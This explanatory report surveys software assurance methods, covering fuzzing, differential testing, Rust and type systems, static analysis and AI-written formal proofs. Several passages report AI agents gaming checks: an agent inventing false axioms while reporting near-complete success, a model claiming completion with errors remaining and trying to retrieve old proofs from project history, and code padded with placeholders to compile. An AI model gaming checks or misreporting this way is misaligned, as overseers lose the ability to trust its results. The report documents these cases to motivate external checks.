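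The calculation works for property-based tests that draw each input independently, but not for coverage-guided fuzzing, which builds new inputs from earlier ones. In the "FUZZ" example, the chance of a crash is zero until the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct letters, and then it jumps to 1 in 1,024. A tester who stopped just before the jump would have seen thousands of runs without a crash and badly misjudged the risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that methods designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk, and that a tester might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

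One alternative is to estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code. An older method counts the pieces of code that exactly one run has reached and divides by the number of runs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run reaches a long stretch of new code and this estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the runs that reached code no other run reached, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the older method's. Even a perfect estimate would not account for faults in code that the fuzzer has already run.

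Fuzzing inputs also differ from the ones users send. If a booking service fails on 29 February, a fuzzer that mutates text at random may almost never produce that date in a valid request, but nearly every customer will send it on that day. A fuzzer can also find thousands of failures on files that no ordinary user would create. The failure rate hardly matters to an attacker, who can send one known bad input repeatedly.

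### The rising cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk fuzzed nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found that discovering each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. Adding machines was much more effective for finding the same bugs faster. With 512 machines instead of one, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute to find vulnerabilities that had taken it 5 hours and 40 minutes.

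Each further bug is harder to find because the remaining bugs are the rare ones. A bug triggered by one input in a million takes about a million inputs to find. If a program has one bug triggered by one input in ten, another by one in a hundred, and so on, each further bug takes about ten times as many inputs as the last. Böhme and Falk give an illustration in which Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million and finds five more. An attacker who wanted another five would then need about 250 million machines.

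They estimated the results for larger numbers of machines by dividing the times recorded on single machines, instead of running them. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes the result because the speed of its own parallel fuzzer grew by a larger factor than the number of machines. Such a speedup would reduce the number of machines needed to find each bug, but it would not necessarily change the pattern that each new bug requires multiplying the machines by some factor. That pattern would still hold if, for instance, doubling the machines tripled the speed.

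Real projects also keep changing, which gives fuzzers new bugs to find. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Fuzzing found a bug in 36 percent of projects in their first session. The share fell below 5 percent by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2 percent, even after thousands of sessions. An earlier study it cites found that recent changes had introduced 77 percent of such bugs.

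New code gets this benefit only if the fuzzer reaches it. The encryption library Mbed TLS grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports, while the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed. Somebody has to write a fuzz driver, a small program that passes generated inputs to a particular part of the code, and extend it as the code grows. A project whose AI agents add code every day could fuzz continuously and still leave most new code untested.

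### A line that ran five million times

FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, although automated tests had already run the faulty line five million times. The announcement does not explain where that figure comes from, but the technical account by Carlini and colleagues shows how so many runs could miss the fault.

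The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and initially fills it with the number 65,535, meaning "no slice yet". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty entry beyond the edge of the picture as a neighbouring block in the same slice, and writes outside the permitted memory.

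Fuzzers ran the line easily, but running it again gave them no new information. Even counting repetitions would have helped little, because AFL, for example, groups all counts of 128 or more together. The oracle was adequate, since AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer, detects the bad write as soon as it happens. But no fuzzer had produced an input that triggered the write. Mythos Preview found the bug by reading the code, guessing what could go wrong and running the program to confirm the guess.

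Anthropic does not consider this vulnerability critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would struggle to exploit it. The search that found it and several others in FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. A broader test better shows how many bugs fuzzing misses. Anthropic had the model look for crashes in about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, and in ten fully patched programs it took control of which instructions ran next. Anthropic reported these results about its own model, though FFmpeg's developers have fixed the slice fault.

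A model that reads code can therefore find faults that a fuzzer would need an impractical number of runs to reach. A clean report from such a model still does not give a failure rate, because its searches are not independent random samples either, and nobody knows which kinds of fault it tends to overlook.

### Comparing a rewrite with the original

When a program replaces an older one, differential testing can use the older program's output as the expected answer for every input. This is the strongest low-effort check on a rewrite, because it covers the complete output and nobody has to write down the rules. It can also cover inputs that a test suite leaves out, such as the text with an odd number of bytes that made the new version of Bun crash. A fuzzer that ran both versions on text of random lengths would have tried an odd number of bytes about half the time.

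Ladybird, a web browser in development, provides a stricter example. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026), its founder describes using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. This part reads JavaScript code, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine executes. Kling directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and had different models look for mistakes. The port took about two weeks and produced around 25,000 lines. He estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand.

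From the start, Kling required the Rust version to produce the same bytes as the C++ version. Comparing the syntax tree and the bytecode can reveal differences that don't affect the result of a test but might affect another program. The two versions agreed on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. These scripts were closer to actual use than a fuzzer's inputs, although one developer's browsing is a small and uneven sample. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default that month but kept the old one, with a setting that runs both and checks that they agree.

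Such a strict comparison also has drawbacks. The Rust code imitates details of the C++ code that a programmer starting afresh would have done differently, and Kling plans to simplify it once he can retire the old version. He ranked compatibility above correctness for this first version, so if the C++ code handles some unusual piece of JavaScript incorrectly, the Rust code must make the same mistake to pass. The comparison has to be looser for programs with more than one acceptable output, such as a function that sorts people by age and may list those of the same age in any order.

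When software has no predecessor to supply the correct answers, a developer can, for some tasks, write a second version that is slow but simple, such as a basic sorting function to check a fast one. A developer can also have two AI models write the program separately and compare the results. If the results differ because a request such as "remove duplicates" is ambiguous, the comparison exposes the ambiguity, but a person still has to decide which meaning is right. The comparison doesn't detect a mistake that both models make.

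Otherwise the tester can only check for crashes, sanitizer errors and violations of stated properties. If a company wants software for a new refund policy, for example, a fuzzer can show that the program doesn't crash on millions of generated orders, and a property-based test can check that no refund exceeds the price paid. A program that refunds nothing would pass both tests, so someone has to state how much each customer is owed to catch it.

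## Type systems and static analysis

A type checker examines a program without running it, so it needs no test inputs. It assigns a type to every expression, starting with the smallest. The number 3 has the type `number`, and "3" in quotation marks has the type `string`, meaning text. Rules then determine the type of a larger expression from the types of its parts. For example, the rule for function calls is:

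If f takes an A and returns a B, and e has type A, then f(e) has type B.

The checker rejects any expression that no rule covers. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A language model was writing a function to check whether a string of text represents a whole number. It converted the string to a number called `num` and wrote `parseInt(num, 10)`. But `parseInt` takes a string, so no rule gives this call a type, and the compiler reports an error. Writing `num.toString()` instead of `num` fixes it.

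Type checkers also reject some harmless programs. Suppose a program sets x to 1 if n(n + 1) is even and to the word "one" otherwise, then computes x − 1. The product is even for every whole number n, so x is always 1. A checker whose rules don't include this fact must allow for both cases, so it rejects the subtraction. Such rejections are one of the compromises that Rice's theorem makes necessary.

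### Type soundness

A type checker is sound if any expression it gives the type T runs without reaching a step that the language leaves undefined, such as calling a number as if it were a function, and produces a value of type T if it finishes. The usual proof has two parts, progress and preservation. Progress means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step. Preservation means that each step leaves the type unchanged. Together, they show that a well-typed program stays well-typed as it runs and never gets stuck, whatever its input.

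A sound type checker can still accept a program that runs forever or stops with a defined error, such as division by zero. Some languages give up soundness for convenience. By default, TypeScript gives the first element of an empty list of numbers the type `number`, although no such element exists.

### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Rust's types also control which parts of a program can use a piece of memory, and for how long. This prevents use after free, an error in which a program returns memory to the system and then reads or writes it again. Here is an example that Rust rejects:

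```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line stores a reference to the first element, which is essentially its address in memory. The third line adds a number to the list. If the list has no spare room, it moves to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, so the last line would read freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program.

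In Rust, every value has a single owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references, but no reference may outlast it. At any point, a value can have either many references that only read it or one that can change it. In the example, `first` is a read-only reference that stays in use until the last line, while `push` needs a reference that can change the list, so the two overlap and the compiler reports an error. Printing `first` before adding the 4 fixes this. The compiler would reject the original order even if the programmer had reserved room for ten numbers, although the list would then stay in place in memory and the program would be harmless.

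### Unsafe code

Some code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Rust programmers can put such code in a block marked `unsafe`, which permits a few extra operations, including access to memory through an address that the compiler doesn't track. Le Blanc and Lam's *Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape* describes this as shifting the responsibility for preventing undefined behaviour from the compiler to the developer. Undefined behaviour means the language sets no limits on what the program might do, and attackers can often exploit it to take control of a machine. Most of the compiler's other checks still apply inside the block.

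The documentation of *Anneal*, a verification tool from a team at Google, gives the example of `unchecked_div_exact`, a function that divides one whole number by another on condition that the divisor isn't zero and the division leaves no remainder. Rust's types can't express these conditions, so the function's documentation states them in words. The compiler therefore accepts a program that uses the function to divide 1 by 0 inside an unsafe block. Anneal lets programmers write the conditions in a form it can check, and it rejects the call. The tool is at an early stage, and its developers warn that parts of it are still unsound.

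A mistake in unsafe code can also affect programs that contain no unsafe code themselves, because nearly all Rust programs use the standard library. According to Slashdot's *Verify the Rust's Standard Library's 7,500 Unsafe Functions*, Amazon Web Services counted about 7,500 unsafe functions in that library in 2024 and 57 reported soundness problems over three years. In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab described several more problems it had found with an AI scanning system. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, explains that safe code could trigger some of them. One recurring mistake was to assume that code supplied by the library's users was correct. For instance, an unsafe block might reserve an amount of memory specified by a user's function, then write past the end if that amount was too small.

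The compiler can also be wrong. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a flaw that lets safe code read freed memory, though the Rust project believes that only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude in December to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and that Claude instead found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory. Such flaws rarely affect an author who is trying to write correct code, but one who wants to get past the checker can search for them.

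### Vulnerabilities in Android and other Rust software

Google's Android team has published the most detailed figures on what Rust achieves in practice. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The count covers changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, both by Google and by outside open-source projects. Vander Stoep published it in November, shortly before the year ended. A share can also fall because other kinds of vulnerability become more common, so the density of vulnerabilities is more informative:

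| | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2 | About 1,000 |
| Basis | One vulnerability in about 5 million lines, fixed before release | Google's historical data |

One vulnerability is too few for a precise estimate. If such faults occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for Rust runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines, and even the upper end is about 1/900 of the figure for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had longer to find faults in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

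The vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, an image library whose unsafe code could write past the end of its memory. Android's allocator puts guard pages around large blocks of memory, and these turned the error into a crash that an attacker could not exploit. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C or C++, they would contain about 200 such vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code does better partly because it gets extra scrutiny, which may not last if AI agents write more unsafe code than people can review. The port of Bun gives some reason for concern, because the memory error that Sumner's AI reviewers caught had got past the compiler and so presumably involved unsafe code.

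Rust also doesn't protect the remaining C++ code. The most severe vulnerability in Android's November 2026 update was a memory error in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice, according to Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026).

A presentation by the developers of Lean attributes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to unsafe code. It gives no source, period or method of counting, so the figure deserves little weight. If the count included only memory errors, the share should be close to 100 percent, because such errors require unsafe code in the vast majority of cases (Kobzol, 2026, *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*). If it included every kind of vulnerability, the remaining third would mostly be errors that Rust's types were never meant to prevent. Kobzol also warns against comparing the number of reported vulnerabilities in Rust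 and C. A Rust library is usually considered faulty if any safe program could misuse it to cause a memory error, whereas C library authors can often blame the caller.

Ubuntu's switch to Rust versions of basic commands shows how many problems can remain in memory-safe code. An outside audit found 113 issues, according to Phoronix's *Ubuntu Rust Coreutils Audit Revealed 113 Issues*, and Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files. The Rust versions could check a file and then act on it later, giving an attacker time to substitute a different file. Each step is memory-safe, but Rust's types don't describe what other programs might do to the file between steps.

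### Type checking while a model writes

Compilers normally check types once a program is complete. Mündler and colleagues checked them while a language model was still writing the program. A model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time the model proposed a token, their software checked whether the program could still be completed without type errors. If it couldn't, the software discarded the token and the model chose another. In the `parseInt` example, this led the model to write `num.toString()`.

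Six models were tested on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks. Type errors accounted for 94 percent of compilation errors on average, so checking only the grammar would have prevented few of them. When the models wrote new functions, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8 percent on HumanEval and 56.0 percent on MBPP. The number of correct programs rose much less, by 3.5 percent in relative terms. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, solved 81.8 percent of HumanEval tasks with the constraints, up from 79.6 percent. Writing a program with the constraints typically took about 40 to 50 percent longer.

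*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same software on the same six models and found the opposite effect. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of HumanEval tasks without constraints but only 72.3 percent with them. The software supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it doesn't let a program call a function defined further down. Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the software would have rejected 982 of them. When the software blocked a model's most likely wording, the model often wrote something unusual or repeated itself until it ran out of time.

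The results differ largely because Mündler and colleagues applied the constraints only when a program had failed to compile, so they never lost a program that was already correct. The same precaution makes sense with any incomplete checker. Biagiola and colleagues also tried a checker that covered the whole grammar of TOML, a simple language for configuration files. With that checker, the constraints improved results by 2.5 percent for a large model and by up to 54 percent for a small one.

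Their attempt to train models to satisfy the type checker is more relevant to current coding agents, which can run a compiler and correct their own errors. The training rewarded a program only for passing the type check. After this training, the smallest model produced more well-typed programs without constraints, but its share of correct solutions on HumanEval fell by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers blame the reward for favouring programs that were well-typed but wrong. Claude had a similar incentive in the port of Bun when it filled in empty placeholders to make the code compile.

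### Static analysers

Type checkers are one kind of static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it. Others check for faults that ordinary types don't cover, such as division by zero, and they usually have to approximate. One method tracks the range of values each variable can have. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 10, and a program computes d = x − x + 1 and then 100/d. If the analyser tracks only ranges, it calculates that x − x lies between −10 and 10, so d lies between −9 and 11. This range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero even though d is always 1.

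An analyser that always overestimates the range of values a variable can take gives false alarms but never misses a division by zero. Many tools drop unlikely warnings or examine only some paths through the program, so they give fewer false alarms but miss some faults. Even at a low rate, false alarms can outnumber real faults. Suppose a program of a million lines contains 100 faults, and an analyser finds 80 of them and gives one false alarm per thousand lines. Only 80 of its 1,080 warnings, or about 7 percent, are real. AI agents can help to investigate the warnings, but most analysers let the author of the code mark a warning as harmless, so an agent told to clear every warning can do so without fixing anything. The software's owner therefore needs to control which warnings an agent can dismiss.

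Linux protects its kernel with an analyser called the eBPF verifier, which examines small programs before they run inside the kernel and should reject any it can't show to be safe. Faisal reports that Anthropic's research also found more than 100 flaws in this verifier.

Static analysis can be exact when the property concerns only the program's text. The *Rust Unsafe Analyzer* for Google's Fuchsia operating system finds unsafe code in proposed changes and prompts the author to request a specialist review. It doesn't determine whether the code is correct, but it lets reviewers concentrate on the small part that the compiler checks least.

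### From simple types to dependent types

A type system can rule out more errors if programmers choose more specific types. If a payment function takes the payer's account, the recipient's account and an amount as three plain integers, the compiler will accept them in any order. Separate types for accounts and money prevent the caller from using an amount as an account, but the caller could still swap the two accounts. Some type systems can also label data as secret and restrict where it can go.

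Dependent types can refer to values, so "a list of n integers" can be a type. A function that joins two lists could then have this type:

join : List m → List n → List (m + n)

In a language with dependent types, such as Lean, a sorting function can have the result type "a list as long as the input". The type checker then rejects a version that always returns an empty list, but it accepts one that returns the right number of zeros. The result type can also require a proof that the output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input. The type is then a full functional specification, and type checking includes checking the proof. Lean can serve as both a programming language and a proof assistant because it has dependent types.

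The drawback is that the author has to supply more proofs. If someone joins the lists in the opposite order, the result has n + m elements, and Lean doesn't automatically treat its type as the same as that of a list of m + n elements. Proving that the two lengths are equal takes one line, but the proof for a heavily optimised sorting function can be longer than the function itself.

Most software uses simpler types, which allow errors like one that Biagiola and colleagues found. The task was to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) from 1 to n. Without constraints, a model had called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The type-constraining software blocked that call, so the model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled, but every value it tests is a number, so if both counts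 use `isNaN`, the function returns [0, 0] for every n. For n = 12, the right answer is [4, 6]. The function's return type, `[number, number]`, guarantees that any result it returns is a pair of numbers, but not that those numbers count palindromes. A dependent type could guarantee that too, but somebody would first have to define a palindrome in a form the checker can use.

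## Proof against a formal specification

A proof about a program needs a precise claim to prove. The usual form is the Hoare triple, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, then condition Q holds when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For example, {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} is true, where x := x + 1 increases x by 1. To check it, a tool replaces x in the postcondition with its new value, x + 1, and confirms that the result, x + 1 ≤ 10, follows from the precondition. The same replacement works for any assignment to a variable, so the tool can work backwards through code without loops, one line at a time, and end up with a single condition that P has to imply.

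A Hoare triple guarantees its postcondition only if the code finishes. An endless loop therefore satisfies every postcondition, so a complete proof must also show that the program stops.

### A loop that finds the largest element

Loops are harder because the number of rounds depends on the input. The author of the proof has to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first round and that every round preserves. The following program finds the largest number in an array a with n elements, a[0] to a[n−1], which it can read but not change:

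```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is n ≥ 1, because an empty array has no largest element. The postcondition has two parts: m equals some element of the array, and no element is greater than m. The invariant makes the same claim about the part of the array that the program has already examined:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ n
- m equals one of a[0], …, a[i−1]
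- none of a[0], …, a[i−1] is greater than m

The prover then has to establish five conditions:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** At that point i = 1 and m = a[0]. The precondition gives 1 ≤ n, and a[0] is the only element examined.
2. **Each round preserves it.** Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. If a[i] > m, the program sets m to a[i]. The earlier elements were no greater than the old m, so they are less than a[i]. If a[i] ≤ m, then m stays the same and is still at least as large as every element examined. Either way, the claim now covers a[0] to a[i], and i + 1 ≤ n because i < n.
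3. **The invariant gives the postcondition at the end.** The loop stops when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, this means i = n, so the invariant covers the whole array.
4. **The loop stops.** The number n − i is never negative and falls by 1 each round.
5. **The program reads only elements that exist.** The precondition guarantees a[0], and the program reads a[i] only when i < n.

A common mistake is to start with m := 0 and i := 0. The program then works for any array that contains a positive number, so a few ordinary tests would probably pass, but it returns 0 for [−5, −2]. The proof fails at the first condition because m has to equal an element the program has examined, and at the start it has examined none.

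### Every input, but only the stated property

The proof covers arrays of every length, so an agent gains nothing by memorising test cases. A program that always returns 9 passes a test on [4, 9, 2], but nobody can prove the postcondition for it. An agent that keeps trying can eventually get a program that violates the specification past an imperfect check, but not past a sound proof checker, which never accepts a false claim.

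A proof shows only that code meets its specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the keys for an encrypted SSH connection. Every proof succeeded, as did the opening exchange between the two computers, but the first encrypted packet failed when the other computer ran OpenSSH, a standard SSH implementation. The specification evidently didn't fix the order of the fields, so the mistake was found only by testing against an independently written program.

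### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

The Dafny programming language and the Verus tool for Rust generate conditions like the five above from the code and its annotations, then pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the condition holds. In Verus, a programmer writes the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`, and the solver handles most of the routine arithmetic.

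The solver can also fail to find a proof, so a rejected program may be correct. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often have to supply the loop invariants and intermediate claims themselves, which requires knowledge that most developers lack. If the invariant for the loop above omitted that m is in the array, the program would still be correct, but the third condition would fail.

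In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author builds the proof from explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The author can use general mathematics and see which claim remains to be proved at each step. Writing proofs this way used to take far more human work. De Moura, who created Lean and co-created the widely used solver Z3, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that this step-by-step feedback suits AI agents better than a solver's pass or fail. He also warns that solver-based proofs often break after a small edit or an update to the solver.

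He has an obvious interest in Lean, and agents have done well with solvers too. The division is also becoming less clear, because Lean now has a command, `grind`, that works much like a solver but produces a proof for the kernel to check. In preliminary results from Lean's developers, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

### Refinement and the slow program as specification

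A program refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the program. If a specification for sorting people by age leaves the order of ties open, a program that lists ties alphabetically refines it, and so does one that keeps their original order, but a program that leaves someone out of the list doesn't.

Refinement lets people divide a large proof into stages. If the code refines a detailed design, and the design refines a short specification, then the code refines the short specification. To divide their proof this way, the developers of the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) put an executable model between their abstract specification and the C code.

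The specification can itself be a program. De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having an AI system write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result. People then need to check only the slow program.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to n is a simple example. The slow program adds them one at a time, and the fast one computes n(n + 1)/2. The formula is right for n = 0, and if it is right for n, it is right for n + 1:

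n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

This proves the mathematics, but a real program may store numbers in 64 bits, and results of 2⁶⁴ or more then wrap around to smaller numbers. When n = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, the product n(n + 1) is 2⁶⁴ + 2³², which wraps to 2³². The fast program then returns about 2.1 billion instead of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, although the correct answer fits in 64 bits. A tester could compare the programs for every n up to four billion without finding a difference. The equivalence proof for 64-bit numbers fails because the product can reach 2⁶⁴. The program can avoid the fault by dividing the even number of n and n + 1 by two before it multiplies them, and the proof then works for every n whose sum fits in 64 bits.

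*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) applies this approach to existing programs. AI agents search for a faster version of a program together with a proof that it is equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so the faster version keeps any mistakes in it. The agents found optimisations that reorder calculations or avoid building intermediate data.

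A proof about a slow reference program does not apply to a fast version unless a proof also connects the two. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, which produces cryptographic evidence that a specific language model wrote a given reply. It has a slow verifier in Lean, with a proof about which claims it accepts, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the two agreed on every test. This comparison is differential testing, so the C++ verifier could still be wrong on an untested input.

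### How Claude built and proved lean-zip

Kim Morrison's conversion of the compression library zlib, known as lean-zip, used the same approach. The agent was Claude, with no special training in theorem proving and no tools built for the task. The work had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of the zlib format in Lean, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. It ran this version on the library's existing tests.
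3. It stated the main properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura described the project.

The readable version is therefore the reference for the fast one, while only tests connect it to the original C library. In symbols, the round-trip theorem is that for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1,024³ bytes and every compression level ℓ,

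decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

"Ok" means the decompressor returns the data and not an error. The level can be any of the 256 values of a byte. Claude also proved round trips for raw DEFLATE and gzip, a related file format.

The size limit, about 1.07 billion bytes, comes from a technique called fuel. Lean normally requires evidence that a function will stop. A programmer can provide it by giving the function a counter, the fuel, that falls at each step. The function stops when the counter reaches zero, even if it hasn't finished. A fixed amount of fuel is enough only for data up to some size, and Claude chose a limit that let it finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

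A later version of the theorem, which Lean's developers published, replaces the fixed limit with one that the user chooses. For every M and every d of at most M bytes,

decompress(compress(d, ℓ), M) = ok(d)

Here M is the largest output the decompressor may produce. This condition is more useful because, without a limit, a small malicious file can expand until it fills the computer's memory.

De Moura describes the human guidance as minimal but doesn't quantify it. He recommends that a designer state a property in ordinary terms and that the AI system turn it into a formal statement and try to prove it. A failed proof can show that the statement needs revision. He also cautions that zlib is simpler than a database or a program spread over several computers, because it has a clear published standard and runs one step at a time.

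### The falling cost of proof

The seL4 microkernel shows how much labor such proofs took before AI. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At that rate, proving a million-line program correct would take more than 2,000 person-years. He argues that for most software, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent.

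*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how the work of writing proofs has changed. Its author, who helped develop the verified compiler CertiRocq, had set aside a proof about one of the compiler's stages because it would take too long. In February 2026 the author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to adapt the method of an earlier proof. Claude wrote the new proof in about four days, often working unattended overnight. The author wrote none of the proof's code, but chose which claim to prove next and explained the reasoning when Claude got stuck.

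| Project | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler (2005) | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 microkernel (2009) | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| One stage of CertiRocq, with Claude (2026) | 7,800 | About 96 hours |
| Rules for borrowing in Move, a language for smart contracts, with Claude (2026) | 39,000 | 27 working days |

These projects differ too much in difficulty for the table to give a reliable speed-up. Ilya Sergey, who led the work on Move, estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work roughly four to five times faster, though people still had to devise the unfamiliar parts of the argument. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a larger saving, with the cost of this level of assurance falling 20- to 40-fold. Agents can also start from the proofs of an existing verified program. *CompCert4Lean* (2026)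 used parallel coding agents to port a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

The 2025 vericoding benchmark, by Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues, measured how often models could write both code and a proof that it met a given specification. It contained 12,504 specifications. Models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The task sets differed, so the figures don't directly compare the languages, but a Lean author at that time also had to write many proof steps that a solver would have found. Most of the tasks were small, self-contained programs. By 2026 agents were working on proofs that spanned many files of a real library.

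Microsoft is using Lean to verify a new Rust version of SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. A tool called Aeneas translates Rust code without unsafe blocks into Lean, where people and AI systems write the proofs. The engineers don't have to stick to a special subset of Rust that is easy to verify, and they keep optimizing the code for particular processors, with the proofs adapted each time. Son Ho, who works on the project, says in the presentation by Lean's developers that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it."

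### Two verifications connected with Signal

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library of elliptic-curve arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses. Signal's protocol also specifies which messages two phones exchange and what an eavesdropper can learn from them, and the library proof covers neither. Inc. Russia, reporting on the research in 2026, said that an AI tool had verified the protocol itself in half a day for less than $500, a task that had previously taken three specialists five months.

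Their system, CryptoProver, ran Claude Fable 5 for 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. People supplied the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, trusted mathematical facts, and the order in which to tackle the proofs. The AI system wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs without changing the library's code. Verus then accepted all 2,031 checks. Sun and colleagues warn that the 11.4 hours aren't directly comparable with the earlier five months, which was calendar time, not hours worked. The 11.4 hours also exclude the time people spent preparing the inputs.

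An earlier attempt shows why passing the verifier was not enough to establish the result. The agent had instructions not to add axioms, statements that the verifier accepts without proof. It reported success on 97.1 percent of the proof conditions, but an audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms it had invented. Ten of the axioms were false for some inputs. One meant, in effect, that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in fresh sessions for $45, so it had been able to do the work without inventing axioms.

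The researchers then replaced their instructions with automatic checks outside the agent's control, which rejected new axioms, changes to the specification and attempts to recover the old proof from the project's history. Running the same model without CryptoProver cost $1,117.17, and the model claimed to have finished when seven errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look up the project's history, but found nothing because its environment was sealed. Sun and colleagues chose favourable libraries and tuned their system on this one, so the system may do worse on others.

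Google DeepMind verified much more of Signal in November. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that cover Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. People and AI systems translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then proved that a compiled program for Arm processors, the kind used in most phones, satisfies those statements.

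*AlphaProof Code* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that this took four weeks. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is evidence that the specification can distinguish good code from bad, at least for those two bugs. The agents marked about 1 percent of the work for people to recheck.

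The program was small and built around Signal's library. It covers conversations between two people, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). DeepMind didn't disclose the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation had made the job quicker.

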